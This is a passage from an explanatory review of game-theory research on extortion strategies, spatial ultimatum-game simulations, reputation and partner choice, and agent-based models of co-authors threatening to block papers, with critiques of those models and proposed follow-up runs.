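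Hilbe and colleagues used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a player pays a cost c to give the other a benefit b. In that game, three other strategies can each invade this mixture and break it up: tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move; unconditional defection; and win-stay, lose-shift (the last line of the table), which cooperates only if both players made the same move last time. They found no Nash equilibrium among these strategies that includes extorters.

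In simulations where players could use any rule based on the last round, extortion did well only in populations of up to about ten players. An extorter never earns less than its partner, and in a tiny group being ahead of one's partner is nearly the same as being ahead of everyone. In a larger group, an extorter also competes with players who earn more by cooperating with each other. Win-stay, lose-shift outperforms extortion in direct competition when χ = 3 and the population is larger than four.

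Extorters can nevertheless help cooperation begin. In a population of constant defectors, they earn the same as everyone else and can become common by chance. Cooperative players can then start to spread because extorters, unlike constant defectors, reward some cooperation. Hilbe and colleagues found that the win-stay, lose-shift strategy displaced the extorters once defectors were rare.

Extortion has much better prospects when the two sides come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers or rulers and subjects, because extorters never face each other. They must still resist the temptation to defect all the time once their partners have learned to cooperate. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and their microbes. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the microbes adapted faster, they gained at first, but the hosts later became extorters and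 took more than 90 per cent of the surplus on average. The side that changes more slowly forces the other to adapt, much as a proposer who keeps making low offers gains from a responder who yields after one refusal.

These results suggest that extortion is more likely to last between people in fixed and unequal roles than among equals who make demands of one another. Extorters can also protect their group by recognising its members. Hilbe and colleagues mention work by Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze on players who carry a tag and extort only those without it.

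### Partners who refuse to adapt

All this assumes that partners learn to accept whatever pays best. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, published in 2014 by Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski, reports an experiment on how people respond to extortion. Punishing an extorter hurts the partner less than it hurts the extorter. Someone who switches from constant cooperation to tossing a coin loses 0.39 a round, while an extorter with χ = 3 loses three times as much, 1.17. Similarly, a responder in the ultimatum game who rejects a low offer of 2 coins out of 10 gives up 2, while the proposer loses 8.

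A partner can also adopt a fixed policy of refusal, such as win-stay, lose-shift. Against this strategy, the extorter in the table earns only 2.36. Raising χ increases its average slightly, but never above 2.67. A player who asks for equal payoffs (χ = 1) and plays tit-for-tat from a cooperative start gets 3, so an extorter that could change its demand would do best to make it fair. The partner earns 1.45 by refusing, instead of the 1.91 available from giving in, and recovers the loss only if the extorter changes or if fairer players are common.

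With these payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift has its own weakness, because a constant defector also earns 3 against it. In Hilbe and colleagues' version of the game, the rule is safe from such defectors if the benefit of cooperation is more than twice its cost.

Xingru Chen and Feng Fu (2023) use the term *unbending* for strategies that remove the incentive to extort. These strategies reverse the roles in Press and Dyson's contest, since the extorter has to adapt to a partner who won't adapt. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports that they can also suppress extortion when players interact only with their neighbours.

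## Evolutionary simulations on networks

In a well-mixed population, a responder who refuses an offer gains little from the proposer's loss, because both compete with everyone else. On a network, agents play with and copy only their neighbours, so a refusal hurts a direct competitor. This alone can keep offers well above zero even when agents have no memory of past play, and the result is easy to mistake for an effect of reputation.

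### How the simulations run

Karen Page, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund introduced the standard version of these simulations in 2000, the same year as their reputation model. Agents occupy the points of a network, such as a ring or a square lattice. Each starts with a random offer p and a random acceptance threshold q. The simulation then repeats the following steps:

1. Each agent plays two games with every neighbour, one as proposer and one as responder. The sum in each game is 1.
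2. Each agent adds up its earnings.
3. At each point, the agent and its neighbours compete to supply the next agent's p and q. An agent's chance of winning is proportional to its earnings.
4. The new agent copies the winner's p and q with small random errors, and all earnings return to zero.

Suppose the agents form a ring, with two neighbours each. Everyone on one stretch offers 0.1 and accepts anything, while everyone on the next is strict, offering 0.4 and refusing less. Neighbours play two games, one in each role. When both are of the same kind, each earns 1 from the two games, so agents away from the border earn 2 in total. At the border, the non-strict agent accepts the strict agent's offer, but the strict agent refuses the offer it receives. The strict agent therefore earns 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, and its non-strict neighbour earns 1 + 0.4 = 1.4.

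The low offerer at the border competes for its place with a richer low offerer (2) and the strict agent (1.6), so a strict agent replaces it with probability 1.6/5, or 32 per cent. A low offerer replaces the strict agent at the border with probability 1.4/5, or 28 per cent, so the strict stretch grows on average. The same calculation works for any strict offer below one half.

The low offerers do not advance because the agents who offer 0.4 refuse offers of 0.1. If those agents accepted 0.1, the one at the border would earn 1.7 and its low-offering neighbour 2.3, and the low offerers would advance. By refusing, the border agent gives up 0.1 and reduces its neighbour's payoff by 0.9.

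Small groups of strict agents have more neighbours relative to their size, so they can spread only if they offer less. *Evolutionary dynamics of the ultimatum game* (Wedgwood, 2010) reports that Page and colleagues calculated limits on the offer of 0.43 for a pair on a ring and 0.342 for a block of nine on a square lattice. The second limit is close to the average offer in Page and colleagues' simulations, which *The spatial Ultimatum game revisited* (Iranzo, Román and Sánchez, 2011) gives as about 34 per cent. In the well-mixed version, offers fell towards zero.

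### Larger and more random neighbourhoods

Wedgwood repeated the simulations on several networks and averaged the results between generations 10,000 and 100,000.

| Network | Agents | Neighbours of each | Average offer | Average threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets everyone | 100 | 99 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Ring | 100 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Ring | 100 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Ring | 100 | 8 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
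| Square lattice | 100 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Square lattice | 10,000 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Random links | 100 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Random links | 100 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Offers fall as neighbourhoods grow, and they fall much further when the links are random. Wedgwood suspects that offers on the larger rings were still rising when the runs ended, since Page and colleagues' results suggest offers of about 0.39 with four neighbours and 0.28 with eight. The low offers without a network depend less on such details. *More Than Opinions* (Krakovská and Hanel, 2025) uses a very different model, in which agents age, have children and can starve. Offers settled between 3 and 9 per cent when any agent could meet any other.

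Kuperman and Risau Gusman (2007), in *The effect of the topology on the spatial ultimatum game*, separated the effect of neighbourhood size from that of neighbourhood order. They used the same copying rule with between 1,000 and 10,000 agents, ran each simulation for two million generations and averaged the results over the second million. They started with a ring and repeatedly swapped partners between two linked pairs, which made the network more random without changing how many neighbours each agent had.

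Average offers fell with more swapping and rose almost linearly with the network's clustering coefficient, the share of an agent's neighbours who are also neighbours of each other. Offers were around 50 per cent in highly clustered networks and close to zero in weakly clustered ones, although random networks also produced offers well above zero if each agent had few enough neighbours.

The equations for a pair of strict agents show why shared neighbours matter. Suppose everyone has four neighbours, and two linked agents offer 0.4 and refuse anything lower, while all the others make and accept lower offers. Each strict agent earns 1 from its partner and 0.6 from each of its three other neighbours, for a total of 2.8. With random links, the pair usually has six other neighbours, each of which deals with only one strict agent and earns 3.4. On the ring, the pair has four other neighbours, and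 two of them deal with both strict agents. Each of those two has two offers refused and earns only 2.8, the same as the strict agents.

Shared neighbours can't be the whole explanation. On Wedgwood's square lattice, no two linked agents have a neighbour in common, so the clustering coefficient is zero. Yet offers were more than twice as high as on a random network of the same size with the same number of neighbours per agent. On a lattice, a strict agent's neighbours are still linked to one another by short paths that don't pass through that agent, so strict agents can form a compact block, whereas on a random network they soon scatter.

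### Whom agents copy

Iranzo and colleagues kept the network fixed, a 40 × 40 lattice where each agent had four neighbours, and varied the other rules. Agents either copied their richest neighbour or picked a neighbour at random and, if that neighbour was richer, copied it with a probability that grew with the difference. In some versions, agents played once in each role with every neighbour, while in others chance decided the roles in each game. The table shows averages over 10,000 runs.

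| Agents copy | Roles | Copying errors | Average offer | Average threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The richest neighbour | One game in each | None | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| The richest neighbour | One game in each | Small | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| The richest neighbour | Random | Small | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| A random richer neighbour | One game in each | Small | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| A random richer neighbour | Random | Small | 0.38 | 0.36 |

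The lattice that produced an offer of 0.015 is as orderly as the one that produced 0.40. Once everyone's offers and thresholds are nearly equal, an agent with a slightly lower threshold completes a few more deals and earns slightly more than its neighbours. If everyone copies their richest neighbour, even this small advantage is enough for the lower threshold to spread, and offers fall with thresholds. When roles or the choice of whom to copy are random, chance outweighs such small advantages, so offers stay where they are.

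Offers in these simulations are fair partly because evolution has stalled. Iranzo and colleagues still regard offers well above zero as the usual outcome, since they found low offers under only one combination of rules. But nobody knows which combination best describes how people change their behaviour.

Outcomes depend strongly on the details of the model. Wedgwood allowed only two offers, 0.49 and 0.01, and gave earnings little influence on copying. Low offers took over the square lattice, perhaps because 0.49 is well above the limit of 0.342 for a strict block. On a ring where each agent had two neighbours, the numbers of greedy, lenient and strict agents rose and fell in turn.

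*Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder* (Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita, 2015) modelled proposers and responders as separate species. Playing nearby partners led to fairer strategies only when differences in earnings strongly affected who reproduced. When these differences had little effect, strategies were generally fairer and did not differ significantly between local and global interaction.

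### Types of agent and well-connected agents

*The Ultimatum Game in Complex Networks* (Sinatra, Iranzo and colleagues, 2008) compared three types of agent. Empathetic agents offer the minimum they would accept. Pragmatic agents want the same share in either role, so one that offers 0.4 accepts no less than 0.6. Independent agents can combine any offer with any minimum. The networks had 10,000 agents with four neighbours on average. Some networks had random links, while others had a few hubs with very many links.

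Sinatra and colleagues also used two rules for updating strategies. Under the first, agents copied richer neighbours. Under the second, which they called *social penalty*, agents with random strategies replaced the poorest agent in the network and all its neighbours. An agent that took too much from its neighbours therefore risked being replaced along with one of them.

| Type of agent | Copying, random links | Copying, with hubs | Social penalty, random links | Social penalty, with hubs |
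|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | Offers near 0.5 | Near 0.5, more varied | Almost any offer survives | Most near 0.75, but hubs offer little |
| Pragmatic | Offers near 0.5 | Near 0.5, more varied | Almost any offer survives | Peaks near 0.3 and 1; hubs offer almost everything |
| Independent | Offers near 0.3 | Near 0.3, more varied | Small peaks at low and high offers | Most near 0.4; hubs offer more than half |

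Empathetic agents are a poor test of the effect of networks, because they reach offers of one half in well-mixed populations too. Their offers can't fall unless their thresholds also fall. Independent agents are a better test, and with random links they still offered about 0.3. Wedgwood's agents offered only 0.10 on random networks where each agent had four neighbours. The simulations differ in their copying rules, network sizes and use of copying errors, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

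Hubs can succeed with almost any offer because agents compare total earnings and hubs play more games. Suppose empathetic agents with four neighbours each all offer 0.5, and a hub offers less. Its neighbours refuse its offers, but it still earns 0.5 from each of theirs. With nine neighbours it earns 4.5, at least as much as each of them. A generous hub with 40 neighbours could offer up to 0.9 without earning less than its neighbours. Others then copy the hub's strategy, whether greedy or generous.

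Social penalty comes closer to deterrence, because a greedy agent can later suffer for impoverishing others. Even so, among the best-connected agents (hubs), empathetic ones exploited their neighbours while pragmatic ones gave nearly everything away. The risk of punishment therefore didn't reliably make hubs generous. The agents also couldn't foresee the punishment or respond to it.

### Fair neighbours without a reputation

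In the models described so far, an agent that offers 0.1 makes the same offer to a neighbour that has already refused it repeatedly. Its neighbours don't treat it worse for its past behaviour, and agents elsewhere never learn about it. Iranzo and colleagues state that their agents have no memory and no information about their neighbours' strategies, and Sinatra and colleagues describe their model as a one-shot game without reputation.

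Low offers become rare in these simulations because refusals reduce the earnings of agents who make such offers, and their neighbours then copy someone else. In the earlier rule for when a demand is profitable, this corresponds to a fall in *a*, the chance of acceptance. *W* and *D*, the full costs of withdrawing and insisting, include no losses from later partners, so no agent drops a profitable demand out of concern for the future.

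A simple experiment could separate the two effects. Moving every agent to a random place after each round would remove the benefit strict agents get from being neighbours, but each agent would keep its public record of past conduct. Erasing the records while leaving everyone in place would do the opposite. Kuperman and Risau Gusman's swaps resemble the first test, although they rearranged the network only once, at the start. The fall in offers suggests that their result depended on which agents were neighbours.

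The distinction also matters for real communities. If a survey found that people in close-knit groups make fairer offers, that wouldn't by itself show that reputation had deterred anyone. Members of such groups hear more about one another, as in the models of news spreading through networks, but they also copy one another and share many partners, which could also explain the fairer offers.

These models also can't distinguish people who avoid ultimatums from people who issue them and back down, because proposers can't withdraw an ultimatum after a refusal, just as in the laboratory game. An agent may offer 0.4 because its ancestors earned more that way, but it never considers a harsher demand that it could later withdraw.

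### Adding a public record

Mandal and colleagues write that, in reputation models, reputation helps players choose partners and keeps proposers from making selfish offers. The effect on offers depends on whose behavior is recorded. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Reputation update of responders efficiently promotes the evolution of fairness*, found that updating responders' reputations promotes fairness, as it did in Nowak and colleagues' well-mixed model. Recording responders' behavior gives them a reason to refuse selfish offers, but doesn't by itself damage the reputations of the proposers who make them.

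Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The reputation-based reward mechanism promotes the evolution of fairness*, studied a different incentive. Agents gain or lose reputation through the outcomes of their games, and a good reputation brings a reward, much as good reviews bring a shop more profit. In such a model, the size of the reward can decide the result. A proposer who offers 0.1 instead of 0.4 to someone who would accept either gains 0.3. If the proposer loses a later reward worth more than 0.3 by making the low offer, offering 0.4 is better even if nobody ever refuses. In that case, the model describes a community that already rewards fair conduct, and doesn't explain why its members would fund the reward.

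*Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (2014) raises another, more basic objection to Nowak and colleagues' reputation model. When two agents play both roles equally often, any offer they agree on gives each of them half the money on average. If both always offer 0.1, each earns 0.9 as proposer and 0.1 as responder, the same total as if both always offered 0.5. Reputation can help agents learn what others will accept, but it doesn't make them prefer high offers.

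The objection is weaker when a population hasn't yet settled on an offer, because a responder known to hold out then receives more than one known to give in. It also doesn't apply when the same person always proposes, as a large employer might, because the size of the offer then determines how much each side gets.

### Adding a choice of partner

An agent may be able to leave a bad partner even if nobody keeps a public record. Krakovská and Hanel describe a model by Gao and colleagues in which letting players replace partners whose offers were too low for a deal promoted fairness. Miyaji and colleagues found that offers became very generous when dissatisfied responders could find new partners, but greedy strategies did well when dissatisfied proposers could do so.

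A proposer who loses a partner also loses future deals, which raises D even if no third party hears why the partner left. The same mechanism favours greed when only proposers can leave, because responders who refuse too many offers lose their partners.

Refusing to play again may achieve nothing on its own. In one of Wedgwood's models, each game had a cost, and two agents who failed to agree could blacklist each other. When a strict agent blacklisted a greedy one, it saved both of them the cost of another failed game, and neither lost a deal it would otherwise have made. The population became nearly uniform within a few hundred generations, after which agents rarely blacklisted anyone, and offers fell close to zero. Wedgwood suggested letting other players see who was on a blacklist, which would give those agents a reputation and let others refuse to deal with them too.

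### Agents that learn from experience

Agents who copy their neighbours don't weigh the future. Agents who use *reinforcement learning*, meaning learning by trial and error, can. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe several models that use a method called Q-learning. An agent keeps a score Q for each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest score. After each round it updates the score of the action it took:

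new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (payoff + γ × best Q in the next situation).

The learning rate α determines how quickly new results replace old experience. The other parameter, γ, plays the role of the discount factor δ.

Suppose a proposer offers 0.2 for as long as the responder accepts it but switches permanently to 0.5 after one refusal. Accepting forever is worth 0.2/(1 − γ) to the responder. Refusing once is worth 0.5γ/(1 − γ), which is more if γ is above 0.4. A responder with a γ of 0.9 who tries refusing can therefore learn that refusing earns more, while one with a γ of 0.2 learns to accept. This example assumes that the proposer gives in after one refusal, whereas in the models both sides are learning.

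In one model that Zheng and colleagues review, two players take turns as proposer and responder. Each chooses a low, middle or high offer and threshold after seeing what both did in the previous round. Fairness emerges when α is small, so that players retain past experience, and γ is large, so that they care about later payoffs. Players first abandon combinations that lead to failed deals. The remaining combinations then shift towards either an even split or low offers. Responders who value later payoffs are willing to refuse a low offer because doing so can force the proposer to offer more. Fairness also emerges when the roles are fixed or random, and when agents form a line or ring instead of a single pair.

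In another model, learning agents on a two-dimensional lattice raise, lower or keep their current offers and thresholds instead of choosing from fixed offers. They reach fairer outcomes than agents who imitate their neighbours, and their outcomes are again generally fairer when they value both experience and the future.

This looks like the opposite of Mandal and colleagues' finding that a longer future can help unfair proposers. The results differ because their copying responders gave in after one refusal, whereas a learning responder can keep refusing for as long as that seems worthwhile.

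Learning of this kind can produce deterrence within a pair, but the player in the first model responds only to what that pair did last time. It doesn't know how its partner treated others, so the result doesn't bear on reputational spillover. Some models do combine Q-learning with reputations, but for the trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest money with another who may keep it all. Zheng and colleagues report that adding reputations substantially increased trust on networks where agents interact in groups.

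They also acknowledge that few experiments have directly tested whether people learn in the way these models assume, and that other models of imperfect reasoning might produce the same patterns. Imitation does have some support, since it accounted for about 62 per cent of people's choices of strategy in one experiment they cite.

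## Simulated researchers who threaten to block a paper

In the network simulations described so far, a proposer can't back down after a refusal. Two models of academic co-authorship add the option to back down. A paper needs every author's consent before submission, so any author can block it, and the order of the names affects how much credit each author receives. The first model covers a single paper. The second simulates thousands of researchers over 30-year careers, and their conduct on one paper affects who works with them on the next.

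### Threats over a single paper

In *Academic Co-authorship is a Risky Game*, Lazebnik, Beck and Shami (2022) simulated teams of two to eight authors. Each author contributes effort every week, and the names appear in order of contribution unless someone forces a change. Publication is worth more to some authors than to others, and each author gains less from it the lower their name appears. Moving from second place to first nearly doubles an author's payoff, while moving from fifth to fourth raises it by about a quarter.

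At any point, an author can demand a higher place on the author list and threaten to withhold consent. If all the co-authors accept, the author moves up and the people in between each move down one place. If anyone refuses, the author must withdraw the demand or insist on it. Withdrawing brings a penalty that counts against the author's place on the list. Insisting ends the project, and everyone loses the effort they have put in.

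Authors in the model know how much each co-author stands to lose, so they make only demands that will succeed. They issue an ultimatum only if every co-author would lose more if the paper collapsed than by moving down the author list. For example, a co-author who has put in effort worth 4 and would lose 1.5 by moving down a place would accept. If a co-author facing the same loss had put in effort worth only 1, they would refuse, so the author would make no demand.

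Lazebnik and colleagues measured how often at least one author would gain from an ultimatum. The rate averaged 21 per cent for two authors and 43 per cent for five. For four colleagues who contributed about equally and valued publication equally, the rate was about 8 per cent. It rose to 65 per cent when their contributions differed widely. When a student gained much more from publication than the advisor did, the rate was 41 per cent with one advisor and 51 per cent with two.

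For teams of five, a simple formula fits the results fairly well:

P = 0.22 − 0.04U + 0.09C.

P is the average rate. C measures the gap between the largest and smallest contributions, and U measures the gap in how much the authors benefit from publication. Both range from 1 to 5. When U is 2, increasing C from 1 to 5 raises P from 23 to 59 per cent.

Unequal contributions matter because people who have done little have little to lose. A specialist who joins after the others have collected the data is in a strong position. The 2022 version of the article concludes that the smallest contributors benefit most from ultimatums, but its results by position don't fit this well. Names are listed in order of contribution, and the rate falls on average with each place down the list, probably because moving up a place is worth less near the bottom.

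Lazebnik and colleagues expect fewer ultimatums in real life, where culture, politics and personality restrain people. Their model also assumes that co-authors believe the threat. They call the threat real because submission needs every author's consent, but that alone doesn't make it credible. If the co-authors expected the author to back down, they could refuse and keep their places, and many of the ultimatums behind these rates would fail.

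The article ends by suggesting further work on reputation. Colleagues who hear about an ultimatum may be less willing to work with the researcher who made it, so a demand that helps the researcher on one paper could do them more harm than good in the long run.

### Thirty years of papers

Bengal and Lazebnik took up this suggestion with a simulation of 10,000 agents over 1,565 weeks. Each agent starts with about six ties, each with a strength between 0 and 1. A new paper begins with one agent, and the team grows as its members recruit others, mostly from their direct contacts. In about 5 per cent of choices, the recruiting agent looks beyond its direct contacts and favours agents it can reach through chains of strong ties. Teams have two to eight members, a little over three on average, and a paper takes between 8 and 88 weeks.

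What happens on a paper changes the ties between its authors.

| Outcome | Ties between the proposer and co-authors | The proposer's ties with other people |
|---|---|---|
| No ultimatum, paper completed | Rise by 0.1 | No change |
| Ultimatum accepted, paper completed | Rise by 0.1 | No change |
| Ultimatum refused, proposer withdraws | Fall by 0.05 | No change |
| Ultimatum refused, proposer insists | Drop to zero | Weaken |

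Completing a paper also strengthens the ties among the other co-authors and creates ties between authors who had none. It is unclear whether this still happens if someone issued an ultimatum and then withdrew it. If it doesn't, withdrawing leaves that researcher 0.15 worse off than staying silent, instead of 0.05.

Some agents are short-sighted and consider only the present paper, following rules based on the earlier model. The others learn by deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of scores in ordinary Q-learning with a neural network. The network estimates the value of issuing an ultimatum or staying silent, of accepting or refusing another agent's ultimatum, and of withdrawing or insisting after a refusal.

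All the learning agents share one network. Bengal and Lazebnik trained it on 500 simulated 30-year periods, during which they gradually switched about 80 per cent of the agents from short-sighted rules to the network. They then stopped training and ran the main simulation 11 times, with the share of learning agents rising from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. The table shows five of these runs.

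| Share of learning agents | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatums per paper | 0.937 | 0.941 | 0.985 | 1.019 | 1.019 |
| Accepted | 0.427 | 0.388 | 0.331 | 0.331 | 0.325 |
| Refused, then withdrawn | 0.391 | 0.449 | 0.596 | 0.678 | 0.694 |
| Refused, then insisted on (paper destroyed) | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.057 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Share of papers completed | 0.853 | 0.869 | 0.914 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
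| Average payoff of learning agents | – | 35,010 | 32,142 | 30,974 | 30,759 |
| Average payoff of short-sighted agents | 27,396 | 26,765 | 25,786 | 25,370 | – |

Learning agents and short-sighted agents both issued about 0.3 ultimatums for every paper they worked on, so foresight didn't reduce the number of ultimatums. But across the mixed populations, learning agents issued more than a million ultimatums and never insisted on one, while short-sighted agents destroyed the paper with about one ultimatum in eight.

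Learning agents were also tougher responders, voting to accept 51 to 60 per cent of demands, compared with 67 to 73 per cent for short-sighted agents. They made their own demands later, typically in week 34 of a project instead of week 24. Co-authors accepted about 51 per cent of demands to move one step up the list but fewer than 11 per cent of demands to move four steps or more.

When learning agents were rare, they earned 30.8 per cent more than short-sighted ones. This advantage shrank to between 20 and 25 per cent as learning agents became common. Short-sighted agents' average payoff was 7 per cent lower in a population with 90 per cent learning agents than in one with none. The population as a whole still finished 11 per cent more papers when everyone was a learning agent than when everyone was short-sighted, and inequality of payoffs hardly changed.

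### Why the demands continue

The earlier rule for when a demand is worth making helps explain this. Bengal and Lazebnik's tie changes make D, the total loss from insisting, very large, but a proposer who always withdraws never incurs that loss.

The reputational cost of a successful demand, A, is zero. Co-authors who give in to a threat become closer to the person who made it, exactly as they would after a paper without a dispute.

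W, the full loss from withdrawing, seems to be small. Suppose the second author demands first place. With the printed payoffs, success makes the paper worth about 91 per cent more to this author. If the demand has the 51 per cent chance of success typical of single steps, it is worth making unless W is at least about 95 per cent of the paper's value in second place (0.51/0.49 × 0.91). A loss of 0.05 in tie strength with two or three people is unlikely to come near that, and one completed paper restores twice as much.

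The loss may matter even less than it appears. Bengal and Lazebnik describe agents as choosing among their direct contacts either at random or in proportion to tie strength. If the choice is random, a weak tie is as good as a strong one until it disappears, except in the few cases where an agent looks beyond its direct contacts.

News of an ultimatum therefore spreads only if its maker insists on the demand. The earlier article suggested that colleagues might avoid someone simply for issuing an ultimatum. The simulation doesn't test this, because agents outside the team never respond to a demand that succeeded or that the proposer withdrew.

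The responders' behaviour is harder to explain. When all agents are learning agents, nobody insists, so a co-author who refuses a demand keeps the paper and the higher place, and loses at most a little tie strength with the proposer. Yet about 32 per cent of demands succeed, and agents vote to accept 60 per cent of the time. Some of these votes may come from co-authors whose places are safe, but a demand can't succeed unless the people who would move down also agree. Learning agents also accepted more demands as insisting died out, from 51 per cent when they made up a tenth of the population to 60 per cent when they made up all of it.

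The likely reason is that their training had ended, so the network couldn't adjust when the short-sighted agents disappeared. During training, some of these agents were always present and sometimes insisted, so giving in could save a paper. A responder also couldn't tell which kind of agent was making the demand. Learning agents see information about the paper, their own record and their own ties, but not how often the proposer has insisted before. The closest substitute is the average strength of their ties to all their co-authors, which doesn't single out the proposer.

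Learning agents therefore benefit from threats that only other agents carry out, much as an ordinary chain store benefits from the belief that some chains enjoy price wars. If learning agents went on learning among themselves, they might discover that refusing a demand does them almost no harm. They would then accept less often, and making demands could stop being worthwhile even though W stayed small. Far-sighted agents may keep issuing ultimatums in this simulation only because their co-authors never get the chance to learn that the threats are bluffs.

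The missing record also means that agents can't build a reputation for toughness. An agent that insisted on every demand would lose partners, but those who still worked with it would be no more likely to give in. Reputation in the simulation can only make agents avoid someone, so the results don't show whether a reputation for blocking papers could benefit a researcher.

### Was insisting ever worthwhile?

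Bengal and Lazebnik asked about locally optimal ultimatums, but the behaviour that disappeared was insisting. Insisting may never have been the best choice, even for someone who cared only about the present paper.

In the simulation, an author's payoff is the paper's base value multiplied by (1 − η)/(place + 0.1), where η lies between 0.5 and 0.8. With a base value of 60 and η at 0.6, the third author's payoff is 60 × 0.4/3.1, or about 7.7. If the third author insists, the paper and the author's effort are lost. That effort counts for at most 1, because all the contributions to a paper add up to 1. If the author withdraws, he or she keeps the 7.7, less a penalty.

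The description doesn't give the size of this penalty. In the single-paper model it counted against the author's place, so at worst it could push the author to the bottom of the list. Even the last of eight authors on the least valuable paper would get about 0.25, which is better than getting nothing and losing the effort. Insisting frees the author's time for another project, but a short-sighted author wouldn't count that. Unless the penalty is much larger than the description suggests, such an author always does better by withdrawing the threat.

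Short-sighted agents still insisted after between a fifth and a quarter of refusals, and they became more likely to insist towards the end of a project, when they had the most effort to lose. When everyone in the repeated version was short-sighted, co-authors refused more than half of all demands, whereas authors in the single-paper model make only demands that will succeed. Short-sighted agents must therefore be doing something other than simply maximising their payoff from one paper.

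This weakens the comparison between the two kinds of agent. Learning agents look further ahead, but they may also make better decisions about the current paper. An agent trained to care only about the current paper might stop insisting just as completely.

### What the training rewarded

Bengal and Lazebnik conclude that repeated interaction and reputational feedback can discipline authors' incentives. Their training method offers a more direct explanation of why the learning agents stopped insisting. Whenever a learning agent destroyed a paper by insisting, it received a penalty equal to its share of the work.

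This penalty was large compared with the rewards. During training, Bengal and Lazebnik divided the base value of a paper by 100, so the paper in the last example would bring its second author about 0.11. If three authors had shared the work equally and the paper was nearly finished, a second author who insisted would lose the 0.11 and receive a penalty of 0.33. An agent could learn from this that insisting is a mistake, even if no colleague remembered it.

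The penalty for insisting does correspond to a loss in the model, since everyone on a destroyed paper loses the effort they put in. But that loss is on the present paper and has nothing to do with reputation. Bengal and Lazebnik write that they designed the training objective to penalise insisting. They also included an optional reward for keeping ties strong but set it to zero in the reported runs. Agents could therefore learn the value of a good reputation only indirectly, by getting more papers later.

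The agents may have had few later papers to learn from during training. Bengal and Lazebnik report that 1,000 agents completed 350 to 400 papers in each training period, which is little more than one paper per agent in 30 years. The training payoffs they report suggest around 11 to 13 per agent, if a paper was worth as much as in the main simulation. Either way, agents in the main simulation finished far more, about 50 each, so they had much more reason to protect their reputations there than during training.

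### Signs that the network matters

The number of papers each agent finished is the best evidence that lost ties hurt agents who insist. When learning agents made up a tenth of the population, they completed 62.0 papers each on average, while short-sighted agents completed 45.7. The learning agents earned slightly less per paper, so their whole advantage came from finishing more papers.

Learning agents finished 36 per cent more papers than short-sighted agents, and avoiding their own destructive threats explains only a small part of that gap. A short-sighted agent issued about 0.3 ultimatums per paper, and 13 per cent of them destroyed the paper, so it lost roughly 4 per cent of its papers this way. Most of the gap must come from learning agents working on more papers, and the obvious reason is that they kept their partners.

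This isn't yet evidence of reputational spillover, because a co-author who refuses to work with someone again after losing a paper is acting on personal experience. In the simulation, insisting damages ties with co-authors and outsiders at once, and outsiders react in every run that Bengal and Lazebnik report. A short-sighted agent insisted about twice in a career, and the damage to either kind of tie could explain much of the gap.

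The formula for outsiders' reactions also seems to work backwards. When an agent insists, its tie with an outside observer shrinks by the fraction

(0.2 + 0.5c) × e^(−s),

where c is the largest share of the work that any of the other co-authors lost. Bengal and Lazebnik describe the damage as fading with distance in the network. But they define s as the strength of the connection between the observer and the team, so it is larger for people who are closer. Suppose c is 0.4. An observer with a strong connection of 0.9 then reduces the tie by 16 per cent, while one with a weak connection of 0.1 reduces it by 36 per cent. People who barely know the team react more than twice as strongly as its close friends.

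Weak ties therefore disappear first, and an agent that insists keeps its strongest ones. If the program uses the printed formula, the simulation may understate how much insisting damages an agent's ties to the people most likely to invite it onto a paper. The formula also changes only existing ties, so insisting reduces an agent's chance of being recruited by a stranger only indirectly, through the loss of contacts who could have connected them.

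The reported payoffs also seem too large for the printed parameters, which allow an author to earn at most 45 from a paper (a base value of 100 multiplied by 0.5/1.1). Short-sighted agents earned 26,765 on average from about 46 papers, which is 586 per paper. The printed discount rate of 5 per cent widens the mismatch. If it applies every week, as the formula implies, a paper finished in week 100 is worth less than 1 per cent of its original value, and papers from most of a 30-year career would add almost nothing to an author's total.

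The payoffs must therefore be on some other scale. The percentage differences between groups are safer to use than the amounts, if whatever inflated the payoffs affected everyone equally. The counts of completed and destroyed papers don't depend on the scale.

Bengal and Lazebnik also report only one run for each mix of agents and describe training only one network. Each run has about 150,000 papers, so chance can hardly explain the steady fall in destroyed papers. But a network trained from a different starting point might behave differently, for example by accepting fewer demands.

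### Runs that would isolate reputation

A few changes to the simulation would separate these explanations.

| Change | What the result would reveal |
|---|---|
| Train agents to maximise only their payoff from the present paper | If they never insist either, foresight isn't needed to explain the result |
| Remove the training penalty for destroying a paper | Whether losing papers and partners is enough to stop agents from insisting |
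| Cut ties between co-authors after insisting, but leave outsiders' ties alone | How much spillover adds to personal experience |
| Choose co-authors at random, whatever their ties | What agents do when conduct has no effect on later work |
| Let outsiders react to accepted and withdrawn demands | Whether reputation can deter ultimatums themselves |
| Show responders how often the proposer has insisted, and keep training | Whether bluffing stops working, and whether a name for toughness pays |

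The agents would need to be retrained after each change, because those trained under the old rules would keep habits that no longer made sense. Training several networks for each version would show how much the results vary between training runs.

The first run would be the most informative. If agents with no interest in the future also stopped insisting, the fall in destroyed papers would show only that trained agents handle a single paper better than the short-sighted rules do. If they kept insisting while far-sighted agents stopped, the case for reputation would be much stronger, and the third run could then show whether outsiders contributed to the difference.

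The fifth run comes closest to the suggestion in the 2022 article. The rule predicts that ultimatums would become rarer if enough outsiders held them against the agents who made them, and the simulation could show how many outsiders it takes. That number would probably depend on how easily agents can find other partners.

### Removing the prize

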